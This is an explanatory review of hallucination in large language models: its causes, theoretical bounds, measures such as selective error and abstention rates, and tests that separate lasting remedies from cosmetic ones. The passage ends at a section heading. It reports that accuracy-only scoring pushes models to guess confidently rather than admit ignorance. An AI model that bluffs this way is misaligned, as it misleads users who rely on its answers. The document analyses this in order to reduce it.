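# Lasting remedies and surface fixes for hallucination in large language models

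## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean to fix its source?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any passage it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The best current models hallucinate less often than early ones but still do so, and the many remedies differ in how directly they address the cause.

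Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they typed "What does PGGB stand for?" into three chatbots. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a closed-end investment fund whose title does not fit the letters. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a tool for mapping the variation among many genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) presented in *Building pangenome graphs*. None of the three chatbots gave this meaning or said it did not know.

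### How a model learns, and where its facts sit

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Pretraining sets them first. Developers run text through the model, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, p(w₁…wₙ) = ∏ p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁), and training lowers the average −log p of the tokens in real text. For a token given a probability of one half, −log p is 0.69; for a token given one in a hundred, it is 4.6. Over billions or trillions of examples the model picks up grammar, style and many facts, since facts such as the capital of France help predict text. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nobody labels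 the sentences true or false. The model therefore learns what text is likely, and learns the truth only where likely text is also true.

After this stage, the model completes text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest scheme, a binary reward, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, which developers call thinking, before they answer. Developers then compare versions of the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and use the scores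 to help decide which version to release.

A model's weights contain no list of facts that someone could open and correct. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews experiments that point to the feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each token separately, as a main place where facts are stored. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, complicate that account. They gave two open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", replaced the activations at the name (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, and looked for the layers without which the model no longer answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, often not neighbouring ones, and most also had at least one alternative route through other layers. Editing a single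 spot may therefore not be enough to correct a false belief. Researchers can still learn a good deal from activations by using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as likely falsehood.

A model can also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the passage leading up to a fact and checked whether it could complete the passage. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four ways, with two wordings in each of two directions (what a band's first venue was, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking they could not recall 25–33% of them. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.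 Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring, since one success counted as storage while recall required success on all four questions. Developers are also likely to train heavily on Wikipedia, so storage may be less complete for obscure matters like PGGB. Even so, some hallucinations evidently come from missing knowledge and others from a failure to recall knowledge the model has.

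### Kinds of error

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers in machine translation first used the word "hallucination" for output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. In work on summarisation, it came to cover any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Researchers then divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Later writers have extended both terms in different ways.

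*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also sets out a plainer division between errors of factuality, measured against the world, and errors of faithfulness, measured against the text that the user supplied. An answer can be factual but unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the document. For someone checking what a contract or a patient's notes contain, that is a failure, and giving the model more knowledge would not fix it.

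A language model's errors about the world include guesses and learned misconceptions, which behave differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, uses the term confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, depending only on the random numbers used to generate the text. When OpenAI researchers asked a popular chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates, all wrong. Asking twice exposes such guesses, but it is little help against a common misconception absorbed from the training data, because the model will repeat the same error every time.

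### Measuring errors and silence

A model need not answer at all. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", in place of a guess, and most of the useful measures depend on how they count it. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one. The same results look quite different depending on the denominator:

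| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 48% | 99% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Selective error | wrong ÷ questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The older model is slightly more accurate. The newer model's error rate is just over a third of the older one's, but much of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions, and it is still wrong more than half the time when it does answer. A model can also decline a question it would have answered correctly, which is called a false abstention. If the newer model would have got 5 of its 52 declined questions right, it made 5 false abstentions. The published totals are not enough to work out the actual number.

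The formula in the last row of the table comes from a different benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The testing firm's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the same formula in *AA-Omniscience*, with the original set of 6,000 expert-level questions. Models answer without search tools and are told to answer only if confident. The rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, but readers often mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the benchmark in late 2026, had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't get right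 gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The rate can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues calculate that such a model would have ranked fourth of their 36 models on net score.

Calibration is agreement between stated or implied confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Likewise, a model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that got everything wrong while reporting 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

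Confidence is useful because a developer can set a threshold below which the model abstains. At a low threshold, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions and get 36 wrong, a selective error of 40%. At a higher threshold, it might answer 40 and get 4 wrong, a selective error of 10%. Plotting selective error against coverage across all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve.

### Where a remedy can act

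A developer who wanted to prevent answers like the ones about PGGB could intervene at several points. The easiest change is to add a line to the prompt instructing the model to admit uncertainty. The system could also search the web and give the model the abstract by Garrison and colleagues. Or it could check the output. In one check that Kalai and colleagues tried, the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they conflict.

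None of these changes the model's weights. Earlier in the process, the developer could change the training reward so that inventing an expansion is penalized more than admitting ignorance, or add more genomics to the training data. The developer could also redesign the model to give it a separate store for facts. The people who run the benchmarks that developers use to choose models could stop scoring "I don't know" as harshly as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", since the usual scoring rewards guessing.

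A surface fix reduces visible hallucinations but leaves their cause in place. A systematic remedy changes a cause, and its benefit carries over to cases it was not built for. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), similarly distinguishes mitigation, which improves or trims an output after the model has generated it, from prevention, which changes the data or the training. As a first guess, prevention methods are systematic remedies and mitigation methods are surface fixes, but there are exceptions to both.

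A fix can be superficial even if it changes the model's weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, one model saw each fact in five wordings, while another saw the same facts only as plain statements. Both then went through identical training on new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". When tested in that form, both were right more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the model with the varied earlier training was right 97.7% of the time, and the other was never right. Four times as much training on the new facts left the second model at zero. These models were small (410 million weights in the main runs), and larger ones may fail less completely. Still, a developer who corrected a model's errors this way and tested it only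 in the training wording would report an almost perfect repair, without discovering that the model failed when the prompt was worded slightly differently.

An external database can be a lasting remedy if the cause lies in how the model stores facts. Invented book and article references are a well-known kind of hallucination, and a puzzling one, because authors publicise their work and its titles tend to recur across the web. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be storage, since a neural network records titles less reliably than a database. If they are right, a system that looks up every reference in a maintained catalogue and cites only what it finds there has replaced the faulty part without changing the model's weights. It could also handle new papers once the catalogue listed them. The benefit depends on the system relying on the catalogue every time, because a model that falls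 back on memory when a search finds nothing will go on inventing references.

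## Why do language models hallucinate, and must they?

Some of the text that language models learn from is wrong, and models repeat some of the mistakes. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data were true, and their proof shows which facts a model is likely to get wrong. Several other papers argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. Their theorems are less relevant to actual chatbots than their titles suggest, mainly because a model can decline to answer.

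### Generating and judging

The proof compares generating a text with judging whether a given text is valid. Statisticians have studied such yes-or-no judgements for decades and understand well why they go wrong. Any language model can also make these judgements, because it assigns a probability to every text, and a text can be counted as valid if its probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that judges badly in this way must also generate errors.

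Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training text follows a probability distribution p that assigns no probability to errors, so p(E) = 0. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that a text it generates is an error.

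Half the items in the judging test are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model accepts a text x as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|. Its misclassification rate, errᵢᵢᵥ (for "is it valid?"), is the share of test items it gets wrong. Theorem 1 is then:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

In the last term, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. This difference is the gap between how often the model generates texts in T and how often they occur in the training distribution.

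The factor of 2 appears in both of the ways the judge can fail. When the judge accepts an error, that error is above the threshold, so the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. This is more than twice its probability of appearing in the test, which is 1/(2|E|). The judge can also reject a valid text. Suppose 30% of training text falls at or below the threshold. Training text makes up half the test, so these rejections are 15% of all test items. The model also generates texts at or below the threshold about 30% of the time, give or take δ. Few of those can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the judge's, less the two correction terms.

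The first correction is small whenever there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. As the 2025 preprint from OpenAI points out, the argument covers any method that fits a model to the distribution of text. It doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular kind of neural network, so a new architecture trained towards the same goal would face the same bound.

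### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess it. How often this happens depends on how many people's birthdays are missing from the training data. They can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their number.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only one about that person. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data do not give that person's birthday. The removed statement is in effect a new draw from the same source, so about 20% of further draws should also concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-off statements the singleton rate, sr.

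The training data contain no information about the missing birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues observe in the paper's supplement that those dates can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. The model's judgements about these dates are therefore no better than chance, and it misjudges half of the 20%. That makes errᵢᵢᵥ at least about 10%, and doubling it gives an error rate of at least about 20%.

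The full result, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E(c)| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here c is a question, E(c) is the set of wrong answers to it, and N is the number of training examples. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. With N at 100 million, the second is about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%, minus δ. With only a million examples, the same singleton rate would give a minimum below 8%, so the bound is most informative for very large collections of facts.

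The one-off facts are used to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. The theorem predicts errors on those missing facts, not on the one-off facts. A model may remember a birthday it saw once, or it may forget it, which would add to the errors. Nearly all national capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee any errors. Models do in fact rarely get them wrong.

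The theorem also gives an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that would err at most about 20.1% of the time in the birthday example, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be. The learner memorises every answer it has seen. For any other question, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training source would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This helps explain why adding more expressions of uncertainty to the training data is not enough. A model that imitates its data learns how often people say "I don't know" to a question, which is different from learning to say it when the model itself lacks the answer.

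### Why calibration enters the bound

Without δ, the theorem would be false, because a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model puts all its probability on one text, which appears only occasionally in the training data, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero.

Pretraining lowers δ. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. They show that δ is the size of the training loss's slope with respect to s at s = 1. If the slope is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training is incomplete. A well-trained base model (one with pretraining but no post-training) should therefore have a small δ. The OpenAI preprint reproduces GPT-4 measurements consistent with this prediction. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities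 matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and much less closely after reinforcement learning.

The paper calls a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it does not make a model's confidence trustworthy. A model that assigned the same probability to every text would have a δ of zero, yet its probabilities would not distinguish true texts from false ones. A model could also report its confidence accurately, abstain whenever that confidence was low and still have a large δ, because it would answer "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training data. A developer can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion without giving up trustworthy confidence estimates.

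Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models. They first trained very simple ones, which choose each item based only on the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title and so on. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. The share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because the models also became less well calibrated, as the bound allows.

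They then disturbed calibration on purpose. While fine-tuning T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times over near the end of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40% although the singleton rate stayed at about 28%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, but it would have gone on improving slowly without the change. With two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and only early repetition helped, by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns explain the gains by suggesting that repetition steers a model towards facts it has learned well. That is useful when the model chooses what to write about. It would presumably do little for a user who asks about one particular person, since the missing birthday is still missing. (Two of the theorem's authors, Kalai and Vempala, reviewed the paper for the journal.)

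By Theorem 1 and its corollary, neither cleaner data nor a few examples of "I don't know" will produce a well-fitted base model that makes no errors about arbitrary facts. Developers can still reduce the share of missing facts, or use post-training to move the model from imitation towards abstaining when it lacks an answer.

### Other sources of error

More data does not help if the model cannot represent the pattern in it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which choose each word from the previous two and were standard in the 1980s and 1990s. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" that settles the matter comes too early in the sentence. When there are C possible answers and only one is right, they prove that

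err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type can reach. Here C is 2 and opt is one half, so a trigram model gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it has seen.

Letter counting is a modern example of a poor model. According to the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word one letter at a time and correctly counted one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the better answer seems to come from a better procedure. Invented references are another example if they come from unreliable storage of titles.

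The preprint also discusses errors in the training data, which the theorems assume are absent. Such errors can only raise the error rate, so real rates may exceed the bounds, though post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Unfamiliar wording can also cause errors. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may instead answer a more common question about feathers and lead. Some questions are too hard to compute, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message. No amount of training would make the model reliably right there, but "I don't know" would be a good answer.

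### When a model has the facts but follows an association

Many errors happen even though the model can state the relevant facts when asked directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test called TrapQA to find such errors, described in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The model being tested had to choose between the two names. In a simplified example, it must decide whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model may pick Einstein because special relativity is so closely associated with him, even though the description excludes him.

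The test has 2,925 such questions, and the models could not search the web. The researchers also asked two separate questions about each pair to check whether the model knew how the deciding fact applied to each scientist. In a further run, they put both profiles in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both facts known | Share of errors made with both facts known | Wrong with profiles supplied |
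|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 0% |
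| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

Knowing the facts does clearly help, but in six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both check questions correctly. Gemini helped write the test, which may partly explain its low error rate, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all.

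Hu and colleagues propose that models give the wrong name because associations that are frequent in the training data override rarer ones. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' frequencies. This result assumes that the question itself does not favor either answer. That ignores much of what a careful reader would use, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

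The experiments are also evidence against one simple version of the idea, that models just prefer famous people. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made errors less often on those questions than on the rest. The researchers suspect narrower associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution, but could not inspect the companies' training data to check.

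A second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices. The paper's motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there, presumably because people usually walk short distances. Gemini answered 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. These errors fit the same pattern, in which models follow a familiar association instead of a stated constraint, though many people would call them lapses of reasoning and not hallucinations.

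Errors of this kind are hard to detect from the model's uncertainty. Using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues measured how often various detectors rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where 50% is chance. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among repeated answers, scored 53%. The best detector that read the model's internal activations scored 66%, and a checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 99%. Teaching a model more facts would not fix the errors it makes with facts it has already learned, but including those facts in its context removes nearly all of them.

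### Does computability make hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the best-known claim that hallucination can never be eliminated. They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another function, f, that gives exactly one correct answer to every question. In their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

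Xu and colleagues adapt Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They consider a broad class of models that a program could list one after another, such as all those that run in polynomial time, which includes every existing language model. They list these models, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define a function f, which gives the correct answer to each question, so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. They also prove that for any single computable model there is some f that it fails to match. They conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations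 through better prompts or by checking its own work.

The proof's weak point is that it constructs f to contradict the models' answers, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or court decisions are arranged that way. Xu and colleagues do list some real tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be true. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge. They maintain, correctly, that a model that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world, but users only need it to be right in the actual world.

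The OpenAI preprint holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and it gives a simple counterexample to the broader claim. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. In a talk on the paper, Santosh Vempala, one of its authors, said that post-training could in principle bring hallucinations down to zero, although the usual scoring gives a model little reason to abstain. The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but such a system would be of little use to most people, and it remains unclear how much a model could answer without ever being wrong.

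Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works this out for questions of logic. Classical results show that, for a formal theory of arithmetic, no program can reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every statement while saying "yes" to everything the theory can prove and "no" to everything it can refute. A program that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles, so once abstention is allowed, the computability limit is a limit on coverage. The limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which is decidable, so a program can in principle answer every question about it correctly, though possibly only after a very long time. The theorem does not show how often a deployed chatbot would have to abstain.

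Another reply is that these errors exist but can be rare. Suppose users ask question number i with probability 1/2ⁱ. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth gets infinitely many wrong, but users would encounter one of these only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily low, whatever the correct answers are, provided that the training answers are correct and numerous enough.

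Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a lookup table that memorises every training answer and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about how language works. Nobody could train a chatbot this way, and they do not suggest it. As with the singleton bound, though, errors shrink as fewer questions fall outside the training data. Together, these replies make the computability theorems a weak argument against a practical remedy. A developer can reduce errors by adding data or by letting the model look things up or abstain, but cannot expect it to answer every question in every domain without error.

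### Validity against breadth

Another group of theorems concerns the range of things a model can write. They build on work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) summarises and extends. A learner is given a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and valid sentences from one of them, without being told which. It must produce new valid sentences from that language. A "language" here is a set of valid strings, so it can represent a body of true statements, and anything outside it counts as a hallucination.

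Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that a learner can always reach a point after which it produces only new, valid strings. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that learners usually cannot work out which language they are seeing. However, their algorithm becomes increasingly restrictive and leaves out many valid strings.

Suppose, for example, that each candidate language is a set of integers. One candidate contains all of them, and the others contain every integer from some minimum upwards, such as −1, −2 or −3. A learner that produces only positive numbers it has not yet seen will never be wrong, but it will never produce most of the negative ones. A learner designed to cover the whole language must either go below the lowest number it has seen, which causes errors if the language has a minimum, or stop there, which misses valid numbers if it has none. More examples do not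 show whether there is a minimum, because any finite set of examples fits both possibilities.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. For most collections of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token, cannot produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones, however many valid examples they see. The theorem rules out a remedy that achieves both perfect validity and full breadth by learning from true text alone, but it allows a model to be always right over a narrower range. The breadth requirement is also strict, because a model fails if it misses a single string. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the validity requirement instead, allowing the learner to keep making errors indefinitely if they make up no more than a fixed fraction of its output in the long run.

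The conflict also disappears if the learner sees examples labeled as invalid. In the illustration, being told that −3 does not belong would show that there is a minimum. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such negative examples let a learner achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered one by one. Pretraining text seldom labels falsehoods, but post-training can supply those labels whenever a person or program marks an answer as wrong. However, the theorem assumes unlimited examples, and developers can check only a small part of what a model might say.

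## How can a lasting remedy be told from a cosmetic one?

Almost any measure that makes a model answer fewer questions will also make it hallucinate less, even if the measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A drop in hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed their cause.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. Its developer then makes it abstain on 400 of the 1,000 questions, chosen either at random or with a good method for spotting likely errors.

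| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Abstains by lottery | 300 | 300 | 400 | 50% | 43% |
| Abstains on well-chosen questions | 480 | 120 | 400 | 20% | 23% |

The lottery withholds 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The answers the model still gives are as likely to be wrong as before, so selective error stays at 50%. The Omniscience hallucination rate still falls to 43%, because each withheld error lowers the numerator by one and each withheld right answer raises the denominator by one. The good method withholds 380 wrong answers and only 20 right ones. Judged by hallucination rate alone, the lottery would seem to have achieved about three-quarters as much as the good method.

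The net score is harder to inflate. The lottery leaves it at zero here, but only because the model started with as many right answers as wrong ones. If the model had started with 300 right and 700 wrong, the same lottery would have raised its net score from −40 to −24.

Suppose the good method is just a threshold on the original model's confidence. The model's risk-coverage curve then passes through a selective error of 50% at full coverage and 20% at 60% coverage. If the developer raises the threshold until the model answers only 300 questions and gets 30 wrong, selective error falls to 10% and the Omniscience hallucination rate to 4%. This moves the model along its curve without changing the model. To improve the curve, the developer has to lower it, for example with a new version that still answers 600 questions but gets 70 wrong instead of 120.

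Moving along the curve can be worthwhile when errors do serious harm. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that claimed reductions in hallucination are often only moves along the curve, and they show how many correct answers such a move can lose. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. Its confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one 71% of the time, within the range of 70–85% that they found in published work on factual questions. To get errors down to 5%, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. At 85%, it still had to give up about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only when the confidence scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong one at least 95% of the time.

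### Two controls

A remedy that makes a model abstain more therefore needs to be compared with two alternatives at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. Comparing it with random abstention shows how much of the improvement comes from simply answering fewer questions. Comparing it with the unmodified model, set to abstain when its own confidence falls below a threshold, shows whether the developer could have got the same result without changing the model.

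To compare a method with random abstention, we need to know what the model would have said when it abstained. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, find out by making the model guess after every abstention. They then subtract the abstention rate on questions it gets right from the rate on questions it gets wrong. In the example above, the good method scores 76% − 4% = 72 points, and the lottery scores zero. Telling a small Llama model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain produced the lowest selective error of any method they tried on that model, but the model answered only 0.2% of the questions and the method scored 0.6 points.

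*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a case in which abstention was close to random. The researchers added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which caused 272 new abstentions on questions that did have answers. Before the change, the models' answers to those questions had an average overlap of 0.70 with the correct answers, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study could not rule out that the models were somewhat more likely to abstain where their answers had been worse.

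Published results sometimes allow a rough check of whether a method does more than make models answer fewer questions. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in it and abstain if the average was too low. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6%. Abstaining at random on the same share of questions would have cut wrong answers to about 11.5%, which is 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The other 2.6 points suggest that the models were better than chance at choosing which questions to skip, or that their answers improved. However, Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as lost value, apparently meaning questions the models would have got right. The comparison models had to answer everything, so the results do not show whether a simple confidence threshold would have worked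 as well.

That second control can overturn a result. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models and tested them on three sets of factual questions. The trained models had an average selective error of 29.0%. At the same coverage, the untrained models with a threshold based on semantic entropy had a selective error of 23.6%.

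Zhang and colleagues also show why a remedy beats the control when it does. If r₀ is the original model's selective error with no abstention and c is the coverage, then the new selective error is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. To get G_ans, subtract the number of right answers the remedy makes wrong from the number of wrong answers it corrects, then divide the difference by the number of questions answered. In the example, r₀ is 0.5 and c is 0.6. The lottery has a G_dis of 0.5, which gives 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5. The good method has a G_dis of 0.95, which gives 0.83 − 0.63 = 0.2. G_ans is zero in both cases because neither method changes any answer.

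They applied this formula to TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers, penalize wrong ones, and score abstentions in between. TruthRL had an average G_dis of 84.3%. A threshold on the original model's token probabilities reached only 59.5%, but one based on semantic entropy reached 84.6%. TruthRL still had the lower selective error, 27% against 31%, because it had learned to answer more questions correctly. Compared only with token probabilities, it would have seemed much better at choosing when to abstain, so the control should use the best confidence signal available.

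### New subjects, formats and long conversations

A systematic remedy also has to work in cases it was not built for. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used a collection of trivia questions and 12 versions of small open models to set a confidence threshold, so that the system would answer only when its chance of being right exceeded 75%. On a different collection, which includes many obscure people and things, the system answered 29% of the questions and got so many wrong that always abstaining would have scored better. A threshold set on the second collection was too cautious on the first. Testing only on questions like those used to set the threshold would have revealed neither problem.

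Changes of format can be just as damaging. Jang and colleagues' small models could recall new facts only in the wording used in training. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to 93–94%.

Most benchmarks use single questions, but in a real conversation a model can build on its own earlier mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Error rates also varied with position in the conversation, so a remedy tested only on opening questions could appear more effective than it is.

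### Different kinds of unanswerable question

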